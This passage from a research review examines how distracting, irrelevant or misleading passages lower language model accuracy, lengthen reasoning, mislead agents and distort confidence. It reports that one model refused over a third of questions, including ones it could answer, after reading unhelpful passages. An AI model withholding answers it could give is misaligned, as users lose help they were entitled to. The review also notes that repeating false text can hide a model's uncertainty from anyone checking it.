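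With the modern retriever, over 60 percent of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages. A hard distractor is a passage that doesn't answer the question but that a model accepts when shown it alone. The paper concludes that retrievers return passages that lower accuracy on more than 60 percent of questions. The experiment doesn't show that, because acceptance was measured without other passages, and most answers stayed correct despite a hard distractor when the model was also given a gold passage.

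### How many passages to include

Each extra passage may contain the evidence needed to answer the question, but it may also be a distractor. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that retrieving five passages finds the evidence for 80 percent of questions, and that the model answers correctly 80 percent of the time with the evidence and 10 percent of the time without it. Overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 66 percent. With 20 passages, the system finds the evidence for 90 percent of questions, but the extra distractors reduce the model's accuracy with the evidence to 70 percent, so overall accuracy falls to 64 percent.

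Jin and colleagues found this pattern in four models. When e5 retrieved the passages, accuracy rose as they added more and then fell or levelled off, while with BM25 it generally kept rising or dipped slightly. The top 40 passages contained the evidence for 90 percent of questions with e5 and 73 percent with BM25, so a longer list could still add more evidence with BM25. Accuracy stayed below those rates at every length, so the model sometimes answered wrongly even when it had the evidence.

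The same decline appears in a much smaller model. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, whose training data is open, on questions whose answers appear in that data. When the gold passage came first, accuracy fell from 44.7 percent with one distractor to 37.8 percent with four.

### Where the passages go

How well a model uses a passage in a long prompt depends on the passage's position. In *The Power of Noise*, with 18 related distractors, Llama 2 got 38 percent of questions right when the gold passage was next to the question, 23 percent when it was furthest away and 18 percent when it was in the middle. Position also affected the harm from random passages, although the paper popularized the idea that they are harmless. Eighteen random passages made almost no difference when the gold passage was next to the question, but reduced accuracy from 56 to 35 percent when it was furthest away.

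Distractors also have more influence in a good position. In the 2025 paper, Cuconasu and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B five passages, with the fifth nearest the question. They varied the position of the gold passage, first with only weak distractors and then with one hard distractor in a fixed position. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Hard distractor | Gold 1st | Gold 2nd | Gold 3rd | Gold 4th | Gold 5th |
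|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| In 3rd place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| In 5th place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Moving the gold passage changed accuracy by at most 4.3 points, while adding a hard distractor lowered it by 5 to 8 points. The distractor lowered accuracy more in fifth position than in third.

Putting the highest-ranked passages where the model uses them best has helped in some tests but not others. Jin and colleagues put the first passage at the start, the second at the end, the third after the first, and so on, which leaves the lowest-ranked ones in the middle. This made little difference with short lists but clearly helped with long ones. Cuconasu and colleagues tried several orders with five and ten real search results, and none was significantly better than shuffling. They argue that the top results contain both the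 best evidence and the worst distractors, so any order that puts the evidence in a better position does the same for the distractors.

The two results are compatible, because Jin and colleagues also saw almost no benefit from reordering short lists. Reordering a long list can move dozens of poor passages to the middle, but a system that uses only five or ten passages has little to gain from it.

### Tests on newer models

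Most of these experiments used small open models, and the harm appears to be smaller in newer models. *MUDDLE* tested three models on 270 questions, giving them a long document containing the answer, either alone or with other whole documents. The added documents were either related (on the same topic) or random (of similar length). With four added, the prompt was well over 100 pages long. Accuracy is in percent.

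| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Source and four random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Source and four related | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

Related documents lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 5.6 points, and random ones lowered it by 1.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score hardly changed, and was slightly better with related documents than with random ones. *MUDDLE* ran each combination only once, so differences of a point or two mean little. When it pooled the tests with two and four documents, the gap between related and random documents was statistically significant for GPT-5 mini, but the evidence for the other two models was weaker.

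The test may understate how much a search engine's results can distract a model. People and a language model selected the related documents by topic and removed near-duplicates, but nobody checked how distracting each document was. Many are probably weak distractors. The grading counted "Not answerable" as wrong, so some of the lost points may come from refusals, which are much less dangerous than wrong answers.

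Passages that assert something false are still a bigger threat than irrelevant ones. Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, multiple-choice questions about more than 2,000 companies. In the misleading version, the prompt contained another company's Wikipedia summary, with the name changed to match the company in the question. The models often copied the false details. Adding irrelevant text to the correct summary also turned some right answers into wrong ones, but less often. Larger models were generally more robust to both misleading and irrelevant text.

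*Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports larger drops on medical questions after changing a single document in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 35.1 percent to 22.8 percent with a conflicting document and to 24.6 percent with an adversarial one. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 57 questions, which would make the drops seven and six questions. Accuracy was often higher with documents that contained a negated claim, so the mistake about *Smokey and the Bandit II* is not typical of passages that deny something.

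## Distractors in long reasoning and agent work

In most of the retrieval tests, the models gave short answers with little or no working. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Agents also call tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, and read the results before deciding on the next step. The extra text gives a model more chances to notice that a passage is irrelevant, but also more chances to base further steps on it.

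### Eleven datasets, four conditions

*Lost in the Noise* introduced NoisyBench, which tests seven reasoning models on 11 existing datasets. These cover retrieval questions, reasoning problems, customer-service tasks that require tools, and "alignment" questions about social bias and the model's attitude to itself. There are 2,766 questions, and each appears in four conditions:

- clean, with nothing added
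- after 100 random documents
- after 20 random chat histories, taken from other people's conversations with a chatbot
- after a hard negative (a related distractor)

The distractors are long, mostly over 12,000 tokens. The table gives average scores for five of the models.

| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
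| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

All seven models did worse on average in every noisy condition, and hard negatives lowered scores the most. The size of the drop varied widely between datasets. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on one set of retrieval questions but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. Larger models were more robust up to a point. In a separate test of one model family, the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters did almost equally well.

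### The 80 percent drop

The abstract reports a drop of up to 80 percent in state-of-the-art models, but that figure comes from a small 8-billion-parameter model in the last row of the table. The percentages are also relative, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss of 29.8 points appears as a drop of 38.3 percent.

The averages are harmonic means, which give the lowest scores the most weight. For n scores x₁ to xₙ:

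H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

With hard negatives, the small model's score on the retail customer-service tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. That score accounts for 72 percent of the sum in the denominator of the harmonic mean. The model's ordinary mean fell 45 percent, from 48.5 to 26.8, while its harmonic mean fell 81 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary mean fell 29 percent, from 80.2 to 57.0.

Most of the datasets use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, rather than plain accuracy, with k set to 8 if the dataset had no standard value. The customer-service tasks use a stricter measure, the chance that all k attempts succeed. With k at 8, a model that is right half the time on every question scores 99.6 on the first measure and 0.4 on the second.

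### Problems with the hard negatives

The retrieval datasets came with hard negatives. For the other datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and a language model checked that they neither contained the answer nor changed it. The printed instructions for the check describe a distractor as an "incorrect option" of the same type as the answer, such as a date if the answer is a date. This description fits a multiple-choice option but not a document several pages long. The checks removed only 2.7 percent of the examples.

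Some of the remaining hard negatives may have changed the correct answer. In BBQ, the dataset on social bias, the correct option is often "not enough info" because the text doesn't settle the question. In one example, two parents refuse to sign a permission slip, and the question is which of them strictly obeys their husband. With the hard negative added, the model's reasoning cites a story in which one parent, Noor, listened to a man called Omar and accepted his view. If the added text contains that story about the same Noor, choosing her is at least partly justified.

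DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93.0 to 33.7 on BBQ with hard negatives. If k was 8, a model guessing at random among three options would have scored about 96, so R1 must have repeated the same wrong answers. The distractors either biased it strongly toward one option or made that option reasonable. In the paper's own results, R1 scored 87.0 with random documents and 85.0 with random chat, yet the paper attributes the drop to 33.7 to random text.

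In the customer-service example, the distractor is in the simulated customer's instructions, so it may have caused some failures by confusing the customer rather than the agent.

Results on the ready-made hard negatives don't depend on synthetic text, but they vary a lot. On the retrieval questions where Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 51 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost fewer than 7. Qwen3-30B scored 28.0 on those questions in the main results and 61.0 as the untrained baseline in a later experiment, apparently under the same condition. The effect is in the same direction in all seven models, but its size is much less certain than the reported precision implies.

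### What the model does with the distractor

The researchers also scored how similar each distractor was to its question and sorted the pairs into five groups. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer output, so having more to read doesn't fully explain the extra reasoning. *Lost in the Noise* concludes that models mistake similar text for useful text and spend time examining it. This is plausible, but the comparison pooled random documents, chats and hard negatives. The most similar group was probably mostly hard negatives, which differ from random text in other ways too.

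Mixing several types of distractor lowered scores more than any one type did, even when the total length stayed the same.

A model can also go wrong without using the distractor. One BBQ question has a lawyer and a bartender discussing how they ended up in their jobs, and asks who did very well in high school. Without added text, the model correctly answered that it couldn't tell. With random documents added, it chose the lawyer. Its reasoning noted that it wasn't sure and appealed to "stereotypical narratives" about bartenders, but mentioned nothing from the documents. A single pair of responses can't show that the documents caused the change, but if they did, the reasoning gave no sign of it.

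Models that reason about images often appear to build on distractors. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compared models with and without extra training in reasoning. The models with this training generally mentioned distractors more often, and their wrong answers were also more likely to mention one.

Attention weights measure how much a model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, put much more attention on distractor tokens when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

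Attention to distractors correlates with errors, but this doesn't show that it causes them. A model that has already gone wrong may attend to the distractor because it is writing about it. A model may also attend to a distractor in order to reject it. A question with five distractors has more distractor tokens to attend to than a question with one, and is probably harder as well. To test for causation, researchers have to change the attention and see whether the answer changes. Hong and colleagues blocked attention to sentences added to medical questions, and accuracy recovered, but they didn't test long reasoning.

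### Counting an apple and an orange

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that need almost no reasoning. A typical question is how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with one to five distractors added. The answer is always two. One set of questions has distractors full of numbers, such as the probability that an item has a certain weight, and the other has pieces of Python code that suggest a different way to count.

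The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the imposed version, the prompt set a reasoning budget and included words such as "think harder". In the natural version, the model answered each question five times with no budget. The researchers ranked each question's five responses by length and compared accuracy at each rank, from shortest to longest. The table shows how accuracy changed as reasoning grew longer.

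| Model | Number distractors | Code distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100 percent to 85–90 percent in both versions | Fell from near-perfect to about 80 percent when imposed, and by less when natural |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fell from 70 to 30 percent with five distractors when natural, with no such drop when imposed | Little change |
| o3 | Stable when imposed, fell slightly when natural | Rose when imposed, mixed when natural |

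In the reasoning they examined, models often started with the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors. The models also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. Older models made a similar mistake on Mirzadeh and colleagues' questions about kiwis and school supplies.

OpenAI's o3 resisted most of these distractors but had trouble with questions that looked like famous puzzles. One question states that in a room of n people, there is a 50.7 percent chance that two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Adding more distractors made o3 more accurate on such questions when the reasoning length was imposed, probably because the puzzle became harder to recognize.

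Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which were much less informative. Including 16 solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning lowered accuracy on some tests with distractors, but models stayed highly accurate on GSM-IC, the test with the soap problem.

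### Hard questions or long reasoning

Long reasoning and wrong answers might go together simply because hard questions cause both. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) gives this explanation for its results on problems with images, where wrong answers to reasoning questions generally came with longer reasoning.

Ranking several responses to the same question by length removes this problem, because every question appears once at each rank. *Lost in the Noise* used this method. Without distractors, longer responses were less accurate on two datasets and more accurate on two others. With hard negatives, they were less accurate on every dataset. The questions were the same in both conditions, so their original difficulty can't explain the reversal.

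But a distractor can also make a question harder. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length had little to do with accuracy on questions that a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. On questions in between, accuracy was highest near the usual length of a correct response and fell when responses were much longer or shorter. If a distractor moves an easy question into this middle group, errors could therefore be linked to length even if longer reasoning isn't what makes the distractor harmful.

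Ranking also can't separate cause from effect. A model that takes a wrong turn early may write more because it is trying to recover. In *SEER* (2025), one model's failed attempts at a single coding problem with no distractors had a median length of 9,489 tokens, compared with 8,296 for its successful attempts. Some very long attempts also fail because they hit a length limit before reaching an answer.

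Imposing the length is a better test of cause and effect, and the results differed between models. Claude Opus 4 became less accurate when the prompt asked for more reasoning, so the extra reasoning probably caused some of its errors. DeepSeek-R1's large drop in accuracy with number distractors appeared only in the natural version, which suggests that its long responses were at least partly a symptom of confusion. The imposed version is still imperfect, because telling a model to think harder may also suggest that the question is harder than it looks.

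### A fact about cats

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, tested three sentences that can be appended to any math problem. One gives general advice about saving money, one states that cats sleep for most of their lives, and one asks whether the answer could be around a certain number. The last is misleading rather than irrelevant because it suggests an answer.

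The best-known result is that the three sentences tripled DeepSeek-R1's error rate, from 1.5 to 4.5 percent. The higher figure includes every problem that R1 got wrong with at least one of the sentences. Individually, the advice multiplied the error rate by 1.7, and the suggested number multiplied it by 2.0. The cat sentence multiplied it by 1.0, so it had no measurable effect on R1, but it raised the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs by 24 percent. According to the abstract, the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but neither of these results supports that claim.

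The comparison also gives the model three chances to fail instead of one. If each attempt had an independent 1.5 percent chance of error, 4.4 percent of problems would have at least one error even if the sentences had no effect. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so the share expected without any effect is probably lower, but tripling is still an overstatement. The sample was 225 problems, so 4.5 percent is only about ten problems.

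The sentences may have had more effect on the length of the reasoning. R1's responses were more than 1.5 times their original length in 28 percent of cases, and o1's in 26 percent. Some of this is ordinary variation, since a reasoning model's responses to the same prompt differ in length. A user who gets the correct answer won't notice the extra reasoning but may still be charged for it.

### Newer models

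Random text barely changes the average accuracy of the strongest recent models in the available tests, but the averages are misleading. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four datasets. They ran each question 20 times with the words and 20 times without, and subtracted the change expected from chance. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any dataset.

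Individual questions changed much more. This table shows the results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

| Model | Change in average accuracy (points) | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 47.3 |

Gains on other questions offset most of these losses. The affected questions also differed between models, with almost no correlation, so testing one model doesn't reveal which questions another will get wrong. Of the new GPT-5.4 errors that Zhang and colleagues examined on this dataset, 62 percent were calculation mistakes.

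They ran these tests with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Raising the reasoning effort partly reduced the instability, the opposite of what happened to Claude Opus 4 on the fruit question. This is probably because made-up words don't give the model anything to calculate, as a statement with numbers does, so extra reasoning mostly helps it catch mistakes.

Tests with meaningful text give similar results. *DERELAB* (2026) gives models a series of updates, some of them irrelevant, and checks whether the models change their answers. GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer after 0.9 percent of irrelevant updates, while Llama-3.1-8B did so after 36 percent of them on the easier problems. But *Seirênes* (2026) misled both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash by adding hints to mathematics problems. The hints began with a valid step, followed by a false one, and both models continued the false reasoning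 to wrong answers.

### Agents and their tools

*Lost in the Noise* also tested models that worked in several steps with tools, including retrievers and calculators. The tools improved scores on clean questions, but with any of the three kinds of distractor, the agents did worse than the same models without tools. The researchers suggest that agents rely too heavily on tool outputs, carry early mistakes into later steps, and call the retriever again on the basis of irrelevant text, which brings in more of it. These explanations are reasonable, but the experiment compared only final scores and didn't test them separately.

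*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on agent tasks with two kinds of noise. User noise includes vague, contradictory or rambling requests. Tool noise covers failed calls, missing data, false outputs and irrelevant text. Success rates fell by an average of 20.8 percent in relative terms. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, tool noise lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 81 to 61 percent. Most of this noise isn't distraction in the sense used here. Failed tool calls were the most harmful type of tool noise, and redundant text was among the milder types.

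The study concludes that reasoning models are generally less robust than other models because they invent explanations that make the noise seem meaningful. Its results for models tested in both reasoning and non-reasoning modes don't clearly support this. The table gives success rates on τ²-bench in percent, before and after adding tool noise, with the share lost in brackets.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
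|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 → 48 (32%) | 73 → 57 (22%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 → 41 (37%) | 69 → 46 (33%) |
| GLM-4.6 | 74 → 48 (35%) | 75 → 56 (25%) |
| GLM-4.5 | 62 → 42 (32%) | 70 → 49 (30%) |
| Qwen3-Max | 57 → 34 (40%) | 87 → 56 (36%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56 → 31 (45%) | 58 → 31 (47%) |

Five of the six models lost a smaller share with reasoning on, although some differences were small. On search questions the results were mixed, and Qwen3-Max lost a larger share with reasoning on. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably make agents more or less robust to noise.

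Wang and colleagues also found that most models did worst when the noise arrived in the middle of a task. They suggest that an agent is cautious at the start and has few choices left at the end, but in the middle it acts on whatever it has gathered so far.

Agents produce many of their own distractors, because the output of every tool call stays in the prompt unless the system removes it. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), models did worse when the answer was in dense tool logs than when it was easier to find, even when the texts were the same length.

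## What distractors do to a model's confidence

Few studies of distractors measure confidence, and their results seem to conflict. In some, confidence holds steady or rises while the answers get worse. In others it falls, as it should, and in one of these the models also start refusing questions they could have answered. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of text researchers added and how they measured confidence. A passage that supplies a wrong answer tends to produce errors with little sign of doubt. When a model makes an error after reading unrelated text, its token probabilities usually indicate more doubt, but the confidence percentage it states can still rise.

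### Confidence that holds or rises

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test. They prompted models for a confidence percentage, giving them a gold passage either alone or with two unhelpful passages of the same kind. They report results mainly for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model of the same size.

Irrelevant and related passages both raised the average confidence the two models stated, even though the passage containing the answer was still in the prompt. Irrelevant passages also made stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this separation, fell by 8.6 percent for Llama and 15.7 percent for DeepSeek on two question sets (apparently percentage points).

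The researchers repeated the test with the gold passage in first, second and third place. This table averages the results over those positions and all four question sets. The last three rows are from Llama runs with no gold passage.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | DeepSeek ECE | DeepSeek AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold alone | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Gold and two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
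| Gold and two related | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Gold and two misleading | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Irrelevant only | 0.27 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Related only | 0.26 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Misleading only | 0.78 | 0.42 | – | – |

Irrelevant passages probably raised the models' confidence only slightly. If the models were overconfident throughout, their confidence can't have risen by more than ECE did, unless the passages also made them more accurate. That limits the rise to about 7 points for Llama and 1 point for DeepSeek. The drop in AUROC also varied between datasets. In these runs, DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.56 on Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, but stayed at about 0.58 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

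Misleading passages did far more harm. Average stated confidence stayed about the same as with the gold passage alone, but ECE rose by about 40 points in both models, so accuracy must have fallen by roughly that much.

The position of the gold passage changes the size of the damage but not its direction, although Liu and colleagues describe the damage as independent of position. With misleading passages, Llama's AUROC was 0.43 when the gold passage came first and 0.60 when it came last. On Natural Questions with the gold passage last, AUROC reached 0.71, slightly better than with the gold passage alone, but ECE was 0.47. Llama's confidence percentages still ranked the answers fairly well but were much too high.

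Zhou, Medina and Chawla looked for doubt in the model's calculations instead of asking for a percentage. Before a model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, each token has a raw score called a logit. They treat a high logit as strong evidence for a token. If a₁ to a_K are the K highest logits at one position, their measure of epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from a lack of evidence, is:

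EU = K / Σ (aₖ + 1)

High logits make epistemic uncertainty (EU) low. Each answer's score is the average EU over the tokens where EU was lowest, which gives the uncertainty of the most certain part of the answer.

They then picked out the questions that a model mostly got right with no passage and mostly wrong with a misleading one. With the misleading passage, uncertainty scores on these questions clustered more tightly at low values in all three main models (Fanar1-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B), whereas a cautious model would have become more uncertain. The effect was strongest in Gemma, while Fanar's average changed only modestly. In one example, Qwen correctly named Joe Biden as the US president from its training data. Given a passage saying that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it named Oliver Trump, with higher logits than before.

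This is good evidence that misleading text can produce errors without visible uncertainty, but EU is an awkward way to measure it. Adding the same amount to every logit lowers EU but leaves the probabilities unchanged. For two tokens with logits of 20 and 18, EU is 2 / 40, or 0.05. With logits of 40 and 38, EU halves to 0.025, although the first token is still about seven times as likely as the second. Averaging the most certain tokens can also make copied answers look too certain. Once a model has written "Oliver", the passage makes "Trump" almost certain, however uncertain the first name was.

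Correct passages also lowered EU, on questions where the answers went from mostly wrong to mostly right. The measure therefore seems to respond to whether the prompt contains an answer to copy, true or false. Zhou, Medina and Chawla didn't include irrelevant passages in this comparison, so some of the drop could come from having any passage in the prompt at all.

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) give the cleanest evidence that irrelevant text alone can raise a model's stated confidence. They took Qwen3-32B's reasoning on a set of mathematics problems, cut off the last 64 tokens, and asked the model how confident it was in the partial solution. They varied only the text before the problem, which came from Shakespeare's plays. The table gives the percentage of solutions that received the highest possible confidence score.

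| Solution written with | Rated with no added text | Rated after 128 tokens | Rated after 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 62.0 | 68.0 | 90.4 |
| Shakespeare | 41.2 | 48.2 | 85.4 |

When the rating prompt had no added text, the model scored the solutions it had written after the plays 21 points lower than those it had written without them. With the plays in the prompt, the gap shrank to 5 points. The irrelevant text raised the scores and hid most of a difference that the model could otherwise detect. The ratings aren't broken down by whether the final answers were right, so they don't show how many of the extra top scores went to wrong answers.

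The model also checked its work less. When it continued the same trimmed solutions for another 64 tokens, it ended its reasoning in 21 percent of cases with no added text and in 46 percent with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare added. The word "wait", which often comes before a recheck, appeared in 11 percent of the continuations without the plays and 5 percent with them. In *Lost in the Noise*, by contrast, distractors similar to the question made reasoning longer. A plausible explanation is that a related passage gives a model more to reason about, whereas Qwen3-32B mentioned Shakespeare only briefly, if at all.

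### Confidence that falls

Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, put one sentence before trivia questions that each model had already answered correctly. The sentence stated either a false fact or a random one. When the question was who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the false fact was that Alfred Hitchcock did, and the random fact was that video recorders were first developed in the 1960s. In some runs they repeated the false fact up to ten times. The table gives the percentage of answers that were still correct.

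| Model | No added text | Random fact | False fact | False fact ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 95.8 | 92.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2 | 91.4 | 78.1 | 57.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 86.6 | 51.6 | 26.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 82.9 | 73.4 | 35.9 | 15.8 |

They measured uncertainty by the entropy and average probability of the answer's tokens, and they analyzed right and wrong answers separately, which few other studies do. Wrong answers were generally more uncertain than right ones, and answers given after a random fact were the most uncertain. A single false fact raised uncertainty on wrong answers by up to 56.6 percent. But as the false fact was repeated, all four models became steadily less uncertain about their wrong answers, by as much as 52.8 percent compared with answers to the clean prompts. Uncertainty about the right answers levelled off.

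Fastowski and Kasneci conclude that a model's uncertainty is a poor way to detect deliberate manipulation, because an attacker can lower it by repeating the false information. Uncertainty could also fall without an attacker if a search returns several pages that copied the same mistake.

Even the less certain answers had fairly high probabilities. The tokens of right answers had an average probability between 0.92 and 0.97, with or without added text, and several of the averages for wrong answers were around 0.90. Averaging over tokens makes an answer look more certain, since the later parts of a name are easy to predict, but a system that accepted every answer above 0.8 would probably have accepted many of these errors.

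Random facts also may not have caused all the uncertainty that followed them. Llama got 17 percent of its questions wrong when asked again with no added text, and 27 percent wrong after a random fact. So almost two-thirds of the errors after a random fact would probably have happened anyway, on questions where the model's knowledge was already shaky. False facts also overturned secure answers. The wrong answers after random facts and those after false facts come from different questions, so comparing their average uncertainty doesn't isolate the effect of the added text.

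Results from models that read both images and text suggest why irrelevant text would mostly overturn low-confidence answers. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), adding irrelevant text cut accuracy from 86.1 to 78.0 percent on one benchmark, and 16.6 percent of answers flipped. Applying one scale factor and one offset to the margin between the model's options brought accuracy back to 84.6 percent, which suggests that the text had moved the margins in a fairly regular way. A regular shift flips the answers that were closest to a tie, and if the shift is small, the model favors the new answers only slightly.

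*Lost in the Noise* reports the other main evidence of falling confidence, a steady rise in entropy as the number of related distractors grows from zero to ten. Its score uses the ten highest token entropies in each response, where the model was least certain. Zhou, Medina and Chawla instead averaged over the tokens with the lowest uncertainty, so the same response could easily score as uncertain on the first measure and confident on the second.

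Some of the rise in entropy may come from longer responses. Related distractors lengthened these models' reasoning, and a longer response has more tokens where entropy could be high, so its ten highest entropies tend to be higher even if the typical token is no more uncertain.

The score also averages over right and wrong answers. In an invented example, right answers have an entropy of 0.1 and wrong ones 0.5. If accuracy falls from 80 to 50 percent, average entropy rises from 0.18 to 0.30, and a user can still find the errors by their high entropy. But the average would also be 0.30 if every answer, right or wrong, had an entropy of 0.30, and entropy would then be useless for finding errors. The rising line in the paper is consistent with both cases.

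### Ten passages and no answer

Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested several confidence signals on the same models and questions, which makes their study especially useful for explaining the disagreement. They used a Llama model for English questions and a Qwen model for Chinese ones. Each prompt contained no passages, ten passages without the answer, or nine such passages and a gold passage that contained the answer. They call the passages without the answer irrelevant, but many were probably related to the question, because they were selected with a search engine and a reranker to make the test hard.

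One of their signals takes 16 sampled answers and converts the entropy of the votes into a confidence score, which is 1 if all the answers agree. The table compares it with simple agreement and with the confidence percentage that the model states with its answer. The figures are Brier scores, for which lower is better. A model that always stated 50 percent would score 0.25.

| Signal and language | No passages | Ten without the answer | One gold and nine without |
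|---|---|---|---|
| Vote entropy, English | 0.126 | 0.305 | 0.030 |
| Agreement, English | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Stated percentage, English | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Vote entropy, Chinese | 0.253 | 0.256 | 0.093 |
| Agreement, Chinese | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
| Stated percentage, Chinese | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |

In English, ten unhelpful passages made the vote-based score worse than always saying 50 percent, but the score was close to perfect when one of the ten was a gold passage. The unhelpful passages improved the percentage the model stated when asked for its confidence, and they did the same for three other ways of asking for a percentage. Liu and colleagues likewise found that stated confidence was better calibrated with retrieved passages than without them.

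The striking contrast comes from one Llama model answering one set of English questions, and it may not hold more widely. In the Chinese results, ten unhelpful passages hardly changed the vote-based scores, and the stated percentage improved only slightly.

Much of the improvement with a gold passage reflects more correct answers, so the separate charts of confidence against accuracy show the effect on confidence more clearly. With no passages, the model was slightly underconfident on the questions it knew best. With only unhelpful passages, it became strongly overconfident and got noticeably fewer of those questions right.

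Besides becoming overconfident, the models refused more questions. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 2.7 percent of questions with no passages and 36.3 percent with ten unhelpful ones. With the unhelpful passages, it also refused a similar share of the questions it should have been able to answer from memory. When one of the ten was a gold passage, it refused none.

Among the questions the model did answer, the share it got right fell from 41 percent with no passages to 17 percent with ten unhelpful ones. The model was therefore too cautious on some questions and too confident on others. The scores in the table leave refusals out, so they show only the overconfidence. Zhou, Huang and colleagues also calculated an overall Brier score that took refusals into account, and Qwen's score worsened from 0.245 to 0.325.

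### Why the results differ

The main experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Added text | Gold passage | Signal | Answers averaged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Irrelevant or related | Yes | Stated percentage | All | Confidence rose |
| Liu and colleagues | Misleading | Yes | Stated percentage | All | Confidence held, accuracy fell |
| Rodionov and colleagues | Irrelevant | Not needed | Stated score | All, with fixed reasoning | Confidence rose |
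| Zhou, Medina and Chawla | Misleading | No | Logits of the most certain tokens | Questions that turned wrong | Uncertainty stayed low or fell |
| Fastowski and Kasneci | Random fact | No | Token entropy and probability | Right and wrong apart | Wrong answers were uncertain |
| Fastowski and Kasneci | Repeated false fact | No | Token entropy and probability | Right and wrong apart | Wrong answers became less uncertain |
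| *Lost in the Noise* | Related | In some tasks | Entropy of the least certain tokens | All | Uncertainty rose |
| Zhou, Huang and colleagues | Search results without the answer | No | Votes among samples | All except refusals | Overconfidence and refusals rose |

A distractor's effect on confidence depends a good deal on the kind of text it is. A misleading passage gives the model a particular wrong answer to copy, and token-based measures then show little uncertainty. A fact about video recorders suggests no alternative to the correct answer, Stanley Kubrick, so if the model answers wrongly after reading it, the fact doesn't make any one wrong name much more likely than another. This explanation fits the comparison between random and false facts, which used the same models and measure. Related passages fall in between, because some contain a date or name that looks like the answer and others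 don't.

The findings on gold passages seem to conflict mostly because the studies use different baselines. Liu and colleagues start with the gold passage alone and find that adding distractors worsens calibration. Zhou, Huang and colleagues start with no passages and find that adding one gold passage and nine distractors greatly improves the vote-based scores. Both results can be true of the same model, since the gold passage can help more than the distractors hurt. In the English test, increasing the distractors beside the gold passage from nine to nineteen barely changed the vote-based scores.

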